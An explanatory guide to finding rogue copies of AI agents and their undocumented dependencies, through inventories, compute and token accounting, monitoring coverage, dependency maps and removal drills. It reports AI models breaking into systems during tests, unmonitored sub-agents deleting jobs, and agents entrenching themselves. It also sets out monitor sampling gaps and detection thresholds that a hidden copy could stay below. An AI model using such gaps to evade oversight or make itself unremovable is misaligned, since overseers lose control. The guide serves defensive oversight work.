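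| Copy | Where it leaves traces | Where it leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on new hardware | Large file transfers, storage, chip use, electricity | The model supplier's bill |
| New process calling a hosted model | The supplier's usage records, network connections, use of a key | Records of the company's own accelerator chips |
| Dormant image | Storage lists, timers and other triggers | All records of computing, until it starts |

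The electricity distributor's agent can't copy its model's weights, which stay with the supplier, but it could pass its instructions and notes to a model that anyone can download. The distributor should count the result as a copy, even if it is arguably a different agent, because it would be doing the same work with the same keys and without approval.

### Building a complete inventory

Inventory reconciliation is difficult mostly because it needs a complete list of what exists. Engineers can only list the cloud accounts they know about, so staff should start by looking for others in the finance department's invoices, card payments and expense claims. Within each account, they need to check every region (a group of data centres), including regions the company has never used. With three accounts and 30 regions, they need to collect 90 lists for each type of resource. A script can do this in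 minutes, but a person using a control panel will probably give up.

Each inventory should cover stored images, disks and timers as well as running machines. Staff then match every item to an approved owner and purpose, as they did with credentials. They can also search for the agent's instructions or for hashes of its files, but a repackaged copy will have different hashes. Staff should therefore examine any item that matches no approval, even if it looks nothing like the agent.

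Suppose the distributor's staff do this and find the following:

| Where they look | What they find | What the company approved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own servers | 2 instances of the agent | 2 instances | Match |
| Cloud account, usual region | 3 images of the agent | 1 image | Two are old releases, which staff delete |
| Cloud account, unused region | 1 image and a monthly timer that starts it | Nothing | Escalated |
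| A second cloud provider, found through a card payment | 1 script that calls the supplier's model | Nothing | A planner's experiment, so shadow AI |

The image in the unused region might be a forgotten disaster-recovery test, but staff should disable the timer before they find out.

A nightly inventory also misses a copy that runs only during office hours. Cloud providers generally log each machine a customer starts or deletes, so staff should reconcile that log as well.

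Even a thorough search can miss incidents if the list of what to search is incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. SecurityWeek reported that the search had missed a separate batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January.

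### Accounting for GPU-hours

Companies that run models on their own hardware can also look for copies in their usage records. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of accelerator chip, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for an hour. A meter counts the GPU-hours used on all machines, and a scheduler records how many went to each approved job. The difference is the residual:

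residual = GPU-hours metered − GPU-hours attributed to approved jobs

The residual is never zero in practice, because some jobs crash without leaving a record and engineers run quick tests outside the scheduler, so a hidden copy shows up only as a rise above the normal residual.

Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 GPU-hours a day. The residual is normally 3 per cent, or 3,000 GPU-hours, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, or 500 GPU-hours. The standard deviation measures how much the residual usually varies from day to day. A hidden copy uses 0.3 per cent, or 300 GPU-hours a day, which equals 12.5 GPUs running constantly. On any one day it raises the residual by

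0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 standard deviations

Nobody would notice that, since chance alone produces a rise at least this large on more than a quarter of days. But if the days are independent, the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days, n, while the hidden use stays the same:

signal after n days = 0.6 × √n

The signal reaches three standard deviations after 25 days on average, so about half of such copies would still fall below that threshold at that point. Three is a common threshold because chance alone exceeds it in only about 1 test in 740. Catching 90 per cent of the copies takes about 51 days, by which time each has used some 15,000 GPU-hours.

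Small, steady use is the hardest to find. If the copy instead did its 25 days of work in one day, the residual would rise by 15 standard deviations.

Some of the calculation's assumptions will not hold in real data centres. It assumes that staff know the normal residual exactly, that this residual doesn't change, and that one day's reading is independent of the next. It also assumes that the agent cannot alter the meter, so the readings should come from a system the agent cannot access.

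| Problem | Days needed to reach three standard deviations, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Staff estimated the normal residual from only 90 earlier days | About 35 |
| Staff estimated it from only 25 earlier days | The signal approaches three but never reaches it |
| High readings tend to carry over (a correlation of 0.5 between one day and the next) | About 75 |
| The copy was already running when staff measured the normal residual | No rise to detect |
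| The copy works inside approved jobs | No rise to detect |

A harmless change can also look like a copy. If a software update adds 0.3 percentage points to the residual, the readings will match the example, so staff should check what else changed before suspecting an agent.

Work hidden inside approved jobs is the most serious gap, because the metered and attributed figures rise together. If a job reserves 100 GPUs and needs only 85, a copy can use 12.5 of the idle ones without changing the residual. Staff can instead compare each job's output with the GPU-hours it uses. If a nightly forecast normally takes 2,000 GPU-hours and now takes 2,300, the increase needs an explanation. But many jobs vary by more than that from night to night, and an agent that designs a job could make it wasteful from the start.

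Dividing the data centre into smaller parts for accounting can reveal a copy much sooner. Suppose it has ten equal clusters whose residuals vary independently. Each cluster's daily residual then has a standard deviation of about 158 GPU-hours. If a copy uses 300 GPU-hours a day in one cluster, its signal is 1.9 standard deviations on the first day and reaches three in about three days. However, testing ten clusters produces ten times as many false alarms, and the division doesn't help if the copy spreads its work evenly. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up small deviations over time, can also find weak signals sooner.

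### Accounting for tokens and bills

The distributor rents its model, and suppliers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, so the distributor should count tokens instead of GPU-hours. These tokens are short pieces of text, often parts of words, and are unrelated to the tokens that programs use to log in.

unexplained tokens = tokens the supplier billed − tokens that approved jobs logged

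Suppose the distributor's approved jobs log 40 million tokens a day. The supplier normally bills for 1 per cent more because the jobs don't log failed requests that they retry. This gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, or 80,000 tokens. A hidden process that calls the model every five minutes and uses 2,000 tokens per call adds 576,000 tokens a day, which is more than seven standard deviations and should stand out on the first day. If the process calls only once an hour, it adds 48,000 tokens a day, or 0.6 standard deviations, and takes as long to find as the 12.5 GPUs.

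Staff should compare tokens rather than money where they can, since prices change and suppliers may discount repeated text. A monthly bill also arrives too late to be much use. If each job has its own key and the supplier reports use by key, staff can see which key the unexplained tokens came from. If staff can also match individual requests between the supplier's records and their own, one unmatched request is enough to start an investigation. As with login tokens, gaps in the logs would produce false matches and false alarms.

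The supplier's bill covers only the company's own account. Canale and Soulis list other routes to a model, including cloud platforms, aggregators that resell hundreds of models, and relays that forward requests from an unrelated web address. Users can usually switch between these by changing a single setting. A copy that calls a model with a key stolen from another company adds nothing to that bill, and neither does one that runs a downloaded model on an office computer. Network records may reveal the use of the stolen key, but finding the downloaded model requires inspecting the computer itself.

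### Finding agents on staff computers

In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for AI agents on Windows computers. Once an hour, it checks which programs are connected to a known model service and whether those programs also run system commands. It combines this with evidence from settings files, installed software and Windows' record of what has run. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services. It doesn't block the agents it finds, but the user must confirm reading a notice about them.

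The tests used 12 synthetic agents (written in three programming languages), 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads. The harmless workloads included ordinary developer tasks and programs that behaved like the agents. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one workstation and compared the program with a signature-based detector and two rules based only on behaviour.

Unlike the behavioural rules, Agent Detector flagged none of the twins. It detected each of the 12 agents in most of the five runs. If that counts as finding an agent, its recall (the share of real agents it finds) is 12 out of 12. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A detector that finds only 78 per cent of agents would still find all 12 about one time in 20.

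The tests provide little evidence of a detector's precision in an office, meaning the share of its alarms that would be correct. Even if a detector raised no alarms on nine harmless workloads, its false-alarm rate could plausibly be between zero and 28 per cent. Suppose 10 of the distributor's 500 laptops run an agent. Among the other 490, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 5 false alarms, and 28 per cent would produce about 137. Canale and Soulis say that their tests are too small to rank detectors.

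The detector's main weakness is that it can miss agents that run between scans. Many model services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector identifies them through the computer's DNS cache, a temporary record of the names it has looked up, which lasts one to five minutes. An agent that worked intermittently showed up in only about one scan in three. If each scan were independent, eight hourly scans would find 96 per cent of such agents, but an agent that always runs just after a scan might never show up. Each scan takes only 154 milliseconds, so a company could scan every minute and the scans would take less than four minutes a day in total.

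The detector also misses agents that run very briefly, undeclared relays, and agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. Agents that edit files or call web services without running system commands escape its main rule, though other evidence may reveal them. It probably would not have flagged the script at Hugging Face that fetched its commands from a public dataset, because the script itself did not call a model.

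An agent that the detector finds may still be an approved one, so staff have to compare the results with their register.

### Anthropic's unmonitored sub-agents

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that some of its own agents had run without monitoring on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) both describe the incident. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and these sub-agents were also unmonitored. Anthropic discovered the sub-agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

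Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record. According to Anthropic's April risk update, the company's threat model excludes honest mistakes, so the deletion itself may fall outside it. The incident is still relevant to detection because sub-agents with worse intentions would also have gone unnoticed until they broke something.

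An inventory of machines would probably not have found these sub-agents, because they ran on an approved cluster at an employee's request. The compute residual might not have changed either, if the cluster attributed their work to that employee. A more promising check is to compare how many calls the model servers answered with how many the monitoring system had access to:

unmonitored calls = calls answered by the model servers − calls available to monitoring

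Every call to a hosted model must pass through the servers that host it, so a count taken there would include sub-agents that nobody knew about, but not a copy running on other hardware with its own weights.

### How much Anthropic monitors

Two automated monitors review records of Anthropic's internal AI use after the fact. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt. The table gives their coverage as of 15 July 2026. Its last column is calculated on the assumption that each call is selected independently. Extended thinking is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

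| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked | Calls needed for a 95% chance that at least one is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent software | Output | All | 1 |
| Other output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output | 5% | 59 |
| Tool calls that might have an important effect, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 11 |
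| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

The second monitor also reads anything the first one flags. According to the commentary, roughly half of the tokens from agent software reach the second monitor.

Low sampling rates are less of a problem for detecting processes that keep running. A hidden process that calls a model every five minutes makes about 2,000 calls a week, so even a 0.2 per cent sample would probably include at least one of them. At that sampling rate, an agent that needs only ten calls to leave a spare access key behind has about a 2 per cent chance of having any of those calls checked.

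A checked call must also look suspicious and then pass a second filter. thezvi reports that this filter cut false alarms about 185-fold but, in two cases, discarded most of the genuine ones. The filter may still be worth using, because Anthropic's researchers read only about 50 cases a week by hand. If a filter discards half of the genuine alarms and all but 1 in 185 of the false ones, the ratio of genuine to false alarms improves about 92-fold. Losing genuine alarms matters more if the losses follow a pattern, because an agent could then stay hidden by behaving in ways the filter tends to discard.

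Some agent use is not monitored at all. Anthropic acknowledged that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of these gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. Its models did not mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. This is mildly reassuring, but a model that intended to exploit a weakness would have a reason not to mention it.

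### Would Anthropic notice a persistent rogue deployment?

Anthropic treats a persistent rogue internal deployment as one of eight ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe. As thezvi summarises the August report, the company argues roughly as follows:

1. Current models are poor at hiding what they do, partly because they need to write out their reasoning to carry out complicated plans.
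2. A model that could set up such a deployment would have to think about it many times, and monitoring would catch it at least once.
3. A deployment large enough to matter would need so much access and computing that staff would probably notice it.
4. Anthropic could then shut it down before it caused a catastrophe.

The evidence for the first step comes largely from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning affect their rewards in some training runs, including in 5.1 per cent of the relevant episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, and Anthropic believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor. The company accepts that several of its other claims fail if its models are good at concealment.

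In its April update, Anthropic considered whether a model might act only in ways that go unnoticed for months. It thought this very unlikely for Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, because less capable models would probably have tried and failed first. That argument is reasonable when capabilities rise gradually, but Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance than previous releases.

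Thezvi disputes the claim that monitoring would catch a model at least once, mainly by citing Anthropic's own record. Anthropic did not notice the first three break-ins during security tests until an incident at OpenAI prompted it to look. Those break-ins are not an entirely fair comparison, because the tests ran in another company's environment and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. Anthropic monitored its internal coding agents much more thoroughly, but that monitoring did not catch the sub-agents on the sensitive cluster, which were also internal.

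The argument that staff would notice a rogue deployment because of its size is convincing for a copy that uses thousands of GPUs. It is much weaker for a small client with a working key, and METR had already judged that agents at Anthropic and three other companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments. If only deployments large enough to be obvious count, the claim that staff would notice them is true almost by definition. A small deployment could also help set up something larger.

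Shutting down a deployment after discovering it may be slow, too, as OpenAI's nine-day search in July showed.

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as very low. It raised the rating to low in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed with the August rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, a more capable model could make the rating out of date even if the monitoring didn't change.

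On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It had also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which should make it harder for an agent to send weights elsewhere or take instructions from outside. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

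## Mapping dependencies that nobody documented

Even after staff have found every copy of an agent and every key it holds, switching it off may stop a service that nobody knew depended on it. A dependency map shows which services need which others. Staff can use one to predict what would fail without the agent, and to find the changes that made the company rely on it.

### How a service comes to need an agent

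The simplest dependency is a call, in which a program sends the agent a request and waits for the answer. At the electricity distributor, the work-order program calls the agent whenever it prints a crew's instructions. Calls are the easiest dependencies to find because they usually cross the network.

A service may also need a file in a format that only the agent can produce or read. The agent saves the file to shared storage and another program collects it hours later, so the network traffic shows only that both use the same storage. To find the link, staff have to match the storage system's records of who wrote each file with those of who read it.

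Some services require a secret, such as a password or API key. If the agent holds the only working key to a supplier's ordering site, staff can't order parts there without the agent. To find such dependencies, staff can list the secrets each critical function needs and check whether anyone besides the agent holds each one.

Dependence on an agent's knowledge is harder to check. After a year of scheduling inspections, the agent may have the only notes on why certain transformers are inspected first. Logs don't show whether anyone else remembers the reasons, so the company finds out only when it asks somebody to schedule inspections without the agent.

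### Declared and observed maps

A declared map lists the dependencies in the company's documentation and code. Staff start from each critical function and work backwards through diagrams, contracts and fallback procedures. They also read the settings files, which usually name the databases and services a program contacts. Staff should not rely much on documentation the agent wrote until somebody has checked it.

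An observed map shows which programs actually communicate. *Seeing Through NAT with Ripple* (Landau, Blanken and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to build one. Developers can add tracing to their code, so that each request carries an identifier that every service handling it records. This gives a detailed picture, but any program without tracing leaves a gap. Engineers can instead send each program's traffic through a proxy, although research cited in the paper found that proxies could add up to 92 per cent to processor use and 185 per cent to delays. They can also watch network connections from within the operating system. On Linux, monitoring software often does this with eBPF, which runs small programs inside the system's core and usually requires no changes to the monitored applications.

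Watching connections is probably the most practical choice for old or purchased software. However, many networks rewrite traffic addresses, so a request from the agent can appear to come from a machine that hosts a dozen other programs. Landau and colleagues' tool, Ripple, solves this problem by adding an identifier to one packet in each connection. In most of nine test scenarios, it found every dependency and reported no false ones. The test applications had only 16 to 34 dependencies each, far fewer than a company with 400 services would have.

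*Model Discovery for Virtual Chaos Engineering with Incomplete Tracing* (Krasnovsky, 2026) reports less encouraging results from tests of three eBPF collectors on three public applications. With tracing switched off, one collector recorded enough to model all seven operations tested in two of the applications, but none in the third. Neither of the other two collectors, as configured, recorded enough on its own to model any operation. When only some services had tracing, the usual way of merging the records left out links that were needed for one application. Even a successful map of an online checkout lacked a usable link between the product catalogue and its database.

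Many companies will have to work with incomplete traces. Krasnovsky cites a 2025 survey by Grafana, a monitoring software company, in which 57 per cent of 1,255 respondents used traces. Grafana recruited them through its own community and industry events, so the share among companies in general may well be lower.

Once staff have both maps, they can subtract one from the other:

undocumented dependencies = observed dependencies − declared dependencies

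Comparing the records with the traffic also reveals dependencies that are documented but show no traffic. Some are obsolete, but others are fallbacks that nobody uses while the agent is working, so staff should test them before deleting any.

An observed call between a service and the agent does not prove that the service needs the agent. Fault dispatch, for example, might send the agent a copy of each job and ignore the reply, and so would work as usual without it. To tell whether a service needs the agent, staff have to know what each of its functions requires and whether another source could supply it.

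### Finding functions with no way around the agent

In graph theory, one point dominates another if every path from the start to the second point passes through the first. On a dependency map, the starting points are the data, equipment and people the company would still have without the agent, and the end point is a critical function. The agent is unavoidable for that function if every working path to the function passes through the agent. Google similarly calls a dependency critical if its malfunction causes a corresponding malfunction in the service.

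To test this, staff can delete the agent from the map and check whether the function still has a path. But many services need several things at once. Fault dispatch needs both a customer's address and a work order, so a path that supplies only the address is no use. A stricter rule avoids this mistake:

a service works without the agent if every input it needs still has at least one working source

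Staff remove the agent and all its copies, including the approved standby, from the dependency map, then mark every service that has lost all sources of some input. Other services may depend on the marked ones, so staff treat those as removed too and repeat the marking until a round adds nothing new. Any critical function marked by the end cannot run without the agent or its copies. A computer can do this almost instantly for 400 services.

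The answer depends on how accurate the map is. Omitting an alternative makes the company look more reliant than it is, while including a fallback that no longer works makes it look safer. In one of Krasnovsky's tests, the map predicted that checkout would keep working without one of the catalogue's two copies. When Krasnovsky tried it, 135 of 800 attempts failed, and the records didn't show why.

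Suppose the distributor built its declared map on day one and never updated it. The map lists three critical functions that use the agent: transformer inspections, line shutdown planning and parts ordering. Each had a fallback that day, so all three could have run without the agent. The table covers the following year.

| Month | Change | Made by | Functions observed to use the agent | Functions with no path around it |
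|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | Work orders come from the agent, with the planning database as a backup source; fault dispatch and emergency repairs need them | Agent, with approval | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Shutdown plans move to a format that only the agent can read | Agent | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | The work-order program loses its unused link to the planning database | Agent | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | The emergency telephone line and storm staffing start using the agent's forecasts | Staff | 7 | 3 |
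| 9 | The last planner who can schedule inspections by hand leaves | Staff | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | The company's own key to the parts supplier's site expires, and only the agent's still works | Staff | 7 | 5 |

In month 11, the declared map still lists only three of the 12 critical functions as using the agent, but seven use it and five of those have no alternative. The other two, the telephone line and storm staffing, could go back to an ordinary weather forecast. Rereading the current settings files would have revealed that fault dispatch and emergency repairs depend on the agent, because the work-order program's settings now name it.

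The agent's changes made it unavoidable for three of the five functions, and staff departures and an expired key made it unavoidable for the other two. The count can't show whether the agent's task required its changes. It is also misleading if staff look only at the latest change. The deletion in month 5 raised the count by two, but it wouldn't have if the work orders had still come mainly from the planning database, as they did before month 2.

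The changes in months 9 and 11 would not show up in network traffic either, so the dependency map has to include people and keys as well as programs.

### People who made themselves hard to remove

The best-documented cases of engineered reliance involve people. David Tinley, a contract programmer, designed software for Siemens. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Siemens Contract Employee Gets Jail Time for Intentionally Damaging Computers* (2019), from about 2014 until May 2016 he planted logic bombs in it, hidden instructions that made the programs malfunction after a certain date. Siemens didn't know the cause and needed Tinley to fix the programs each time. He received six months in prison and a $7,500 fine.

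Tinley, a Siemens contractor, planted logic bombs in spreadsheets for managing orders, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Siemens Contractor Jailed for Planting Logic Bombs*, which cites the legal news service Law360. Siemens discovered the scheme when a spreadsheet failed while he was out of town and he gave staff the password. He paid the company $42,000 in restitution for the repair work.

A network map would probably have missed this dependency, because the spreadsheets didn't need to contact Tinley. The repair records would have been more useful, because the same person kept fixing the same programs. An operator can check for this pattern by listing repeated faults and who repaired each one. If an agent makes every repair to a program it wrote, an engineer should make the next one.

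Terry Childs was the principal engineer of FiberWAN, the network that gave San Francisco's departments access to email, databases and the internet. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013) describes how a colleague returned to the project in the spring of 2007 and found that the passwords had changed and that Childs refused to share the new ones. That May, a department had trouble reaching a database while Childs was away, and the colleague told their manager that he couldn't get into the network to fix it.

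The city therefore knew about the problem more than a year before it became a crisis. The manager hoped to finish the project before confronting Childs, and expected a password recovery feature to let the city back in if necessary. He later agreed that Childs could disable this feature on one department's equipment, but Childs disabled it on every department's. Childs also kept the core routers' configurations only in memory that a power cut would erase. Before extended absences, Childs gave the manager a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. The manager always returned it unopened, so nobody found out whether the passwords worked.

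On 9 July 2008 the city reassigned Childs, who gave his managers false passwords. Engineers could not administer the network until 21 July, when he gave the mayor the correct passwords. They had to postpone building maintenance that required a power cut, because losing power might have erased the configurations. The city paid consultants $646,000 and used staff time worth $220,000. Childs testified that he had been protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. A jury convicted him of disrupting or denying computer services, and the appeal court upheld the conviction.

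FiberWAN kept running throughout. It had five linked core routers, so traffic could go around one that failed, but nobody could change or repair the network without Childs. A dependency map should therefore treat maintenance as a separate function. The distributor's services might run for weeks without the agent while nobody could safely change their settings.

Davis Lu, a software developer, wrote a "kill switch" that locked out all users if his account in the company's directory became inactive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, his sabotage followed a 2018 reorganisation that reduced his duties and access. The kill switch took effect when the company put him on leave in September 2019 and affected thousands of users. A judge sentenced Lu to four years in prison. The department did not name his employer,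 but Gizmodo's *A Dev Built a Kill Switch That Activated When He Got Fired* cites a local report that it was Eaton, a power management company.

Eaton's engineers found Lu's code because he had also caused more obvious damage. Servers crashed in August 2019 and the company found unauthorised code on one of them, according to the indictment summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*. Engineers traced the code to Lu's user ID and to a server that only he could access, according to PC Gamer's *Coder faces 10 years' jailtime for creating a 'kill switch'*, and that server also held the kill switch.

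Many programs look up accounts in a directory, so Lu's lookup might not have stood out on an observed map. Staff are more likely to find a check like this by searching the code for the agent's account name, or by disabling the account on a copy of the system and trying to log in. Some checks on whether the agent is running are legitimate. For example, a scheduling program might switch to a manual plan when the agent stops, so staff need to read the code to see how each program responds.

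These cases are an imperfect guide to AI agents. All three men were prosecuted after something visibly failed, so we can't tell from their cases how often engineered reliance goes unnoticed. The men also had jobs or income to protect. Prosecutors argued that Childs wanted to avoid being laid off, and he had told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom", which he later described as a joke. The agents in the July intrusion, by contrast, showed little concern for their own survival. An agent could make itself unavoidable just because that was the quickest way to finish a task.

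An agent may also be easier to remove than a person in some ways. The city needed Childs to give up his passwords, whereas a company can usually read an agent's files without its cooperation, or run a copy in isolation to learn how it does the job. But one model may work for hundreds of companies at once and create the same dependency in all of them.

### Rare, seasonal and human dependencies

A dependency map built from observation contains only the dependencies that were active during the observation period. Trivedi and Pranava (2026), in *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF*, found 32 dependencies in three minutes of network traffic, but they had built the 20-service test system themselves. Landau and colleagues found that the time needed to complete a map depended more on how often services communicated than on how many services there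 were.

If a service contacts the agent at a fixed interval and staff start watching at a random moment, their chance of seeing a contact is the length of the observation divided by the interval, up to 100 per cent. The same calculation gives the chance that a short disconnection will interrupt a contact.

| How often the service contacts the agent | Seen in 3 minutes of traffic | Seen in 35 days of traffic | Interrupted by a 15-minute disconnection |
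|---|---|---|---|
| Every 5 minutes | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hourly | 5% | 100% | 25% |
| Daily | 0.2% | 100% | 1% |
| Monthly | Less than 0.01% | 100% | 0.03% |
| Yearly | Less than 0.001% | 10% | 0.003% |

At the distributor, 35 days of observation could miss storm staffing, which may use the agent heavily in January and not at all in June. Staff can keep updating the observed map all year, but in the meantime they should go through the calendar of annual reports, seasonal plans and licence renewals and ask who or what handles each one.

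People's reliance on the agent is harder to see in network traffic. If a duty manager asks the agent every morning which crew is nearest to a fault, the trace shows a laptop connecting to the agent but not the decision that followed. If the manager reads the answer out over the radio, the crew's dependence may leave no computer record. Interviews can uncover some of this, particularly if the interviewer asks when someone last did the job without the agent and who else could do it. People tend to overestimate skills they haven't used for a while, so it is better to watch them try the job without the agent.

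### Disconnecting the agent for a few minutes

Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users come to rely on the performance they get, even when it is much better than Google promised. Chubby, an internal service that helps other programs coordinate, failed so rarely that teams began to assume it would always be available. Google therefore began taking it offline deliberately in any quarter when real failures hadn't used up the permitted downtime. These planned outages expose unreasonable dependencies soon after teams add them, when the dependencies are still easy to fix.

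Engineers can look for undocumented dependencies on an agent by blocking its network connections for perhaps 15 minutes, using a firewall the agent can't change, and watching which services slow down or fail. They should also disconnect any standby, which may otherwise take over and hide the result. Leaving the agent's keys in place lets them restore it quickly. They should agree beforehand who can end the test and under what conditions. If even a short failure could endanger someone, they should run the test on a copy of the system instead.

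Staff should also keep the date out of any calendar the agent can read. An agent trying only to help might prepare its results in advance, and the services that depend on it would then appear to work without it.

Stored data can have the same effect. Krasnovsky switched off a database in a social networking application, and all 720 operations checked still appeared to succeed. Some relied on a cache, a temporary store of recent data. The application also acknowledged 252 new posts, but this did not prove that it had saved them. After reconnecting an agent, staff should therefore check that the work done in the meantime reached its destination, as well as checking the monitoring screens for errors.

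At the distributor, a 15-minute disconnection would stop new work orders almost immediately, so fault dispatch and emergency repairs would fail while a dispatcher wrote orders by hand. Inspections, shutdown planning and parts ordering would seem unaffected because this week's plans already exist and the warehouse has stock. The test would reveal only two of the five functions that have no path around the agent.

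Staff can find more dependencies by deliberately doing the rarer jobs while the agent is off. A planner who tries to open next month's shutdown plan will find that nothing can read the file, and a buyer who tries to log in to the supplier's site will find that the company's key has expired. These two discoveries bring the total to four. The fifth function, scheduling inspections by hand, would take a trained planner a full working day, so only a longer removal drill can test it.

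## Testing whether the fallback procedures still work

Staff can only find out whether they could schedule inspections without the agent by doing the whole job with the fallback procedure. Nobody uses that procedure while the agent is running, so it may have stopped working months ago without anyone noticing.

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, meant to clear a secondary database server but deleted the data on the main one. GitLab reported that only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. According to Engineering Playbook's *GitLab 2017*, the company then found that none of its five backup and replication mechanisms had worked. The daily backup files were empty because of a mismatch between database versions. Brent Ozar's *SQL Server DBA’s Guide to the Gitlab Outage* notes that the backups had been failing silently.

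GitLab permanently lost more than six hours of changes, affecting roughly 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts. Automatic snapshots ran only once a day, so it would probably have lost more if an engineer hadn't happened to take one by hand about six hours earlier.

### How a fallback decays

| What goes wrong | Ordinary cause | Change an agent could make | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data format changes | A supplier's update | Saves files in a format the fallback can't read | History of the export settings |
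| Backup omits a component | An engineer adds a database and forgets to back it up | Moves data to a new store without adding it to the backup | A store that is in the inventory but not on the backup list |
| Old equipment or software disappears | A licence runs out | Asks to retire a program that "nobody uses" | The retirement request and the asset register |
| Instructions go stale | Nobody updates them | Edits them, or renames something they mention | Document history, or a name that no longer exists |
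| Staff lose practice | The agent does the job | None needed | Staff and training records |

Most of these changes look like routine maintenance, and some are. An agent may have a good reason to move data to a new store, and an engineer may approve the move without thinking about the backup. The change history then contains the approved move, but nothing in it shows that nobody added the new store to the backups. Staff can find the gap only by comparing the list of data stores with the list of what the company backs up.

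A request to retire old software can be equally hard to fault. If the stated reason is that nobody has opened a program for a year, that may be because the program is for emergencies. The reviewer should check the fallback procedures before agreeing.

Instructions can also become wrong without anyone editing them. If the agent renames a folder, a procedure that uses the old name stops working, and the document's edit history won't reveal the problem. A simple script can check whether every file, program and account named in a procedure still exists.

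### How quickly people lose a skill

Some of the few direct measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen, so researchers can test whether doctors who have got used to the software find fewer growths without it than they did before they started using it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of this effect. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 unassisted procedures by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so the season or a different mix of patients might explain some of the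 fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI software. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures beforehand and 27.2 per cent afterwards. However, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland remains possible.

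All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a planner whose agent does the scheduling may go a year without scheduling an inspection by hand. The planner's skill will probably fade more than theirs did, but we can't tell from the studies how fast, so a company will have to time its own staff.

### A removal drill, step by step

In a removal drill, staff take the agent away and do one of its jobs without it. At the electricity distributor, a drill could go like this:

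1. **Choose one function.** The distributor chooses inspection scheduling, because a delay there doesn't cut off anyone's power.
2. **Set a time limit.** The drill lasts at most two working days, or 16 hours. A named manager can end it sooner and return the job to the agent.
3. **Withdraw the agent's access.** Staff suspend its keys, its scheduled jobs and both of its instances, but delete nothing. They also set aside any schedules it has prepared in advance.
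4. **Run the fallback.** The planners who would be on duty in a real emergency do the work, using only the written procedure.
5. **Restore the data from backup in isolation.** The restored copy runs on machines with no connection to the live system, where it can't overwrite current data or restart one of the agent's jobs.
6. **Record what fails.** An observer times each step and notes every workaround, including a phone call to a former colleague.
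7. **Trace each failure to a change.** Staff use the change history, asset register and training records to find out who changed what, then repair the fault and repeat the step.

When the drill ends, staff can restore only the access that the company's register lists, so any unapproved key they suspended stays off.

Suppose the distributor runs this drill in month 12. The last planner who could schedule inspections by hand left in month 9, so two newer colleagues follow the procedure.

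| What fails | Time lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection history won't open | 3 hours | The agent changed the file format, which its task didn't require |
| The restored database lacks the inspection intervals | 2 hours | The agent moved them with approval, but nobody updated the backup |
| The procedure names a program that no longer exists | 1 hour | Staff retired it |
| The planners are slow to rank the transformers | The rest of the drill | Nobody trained them |

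The planners spend six hours on problems they would have to solve only once. In the remaining ten hours they finish a seventh of the schedule. The whole job would therefore take about 6 + 7 × 10 = 76 hours, or nearly two working weeks, whereas it would have taken eight hours on day one.

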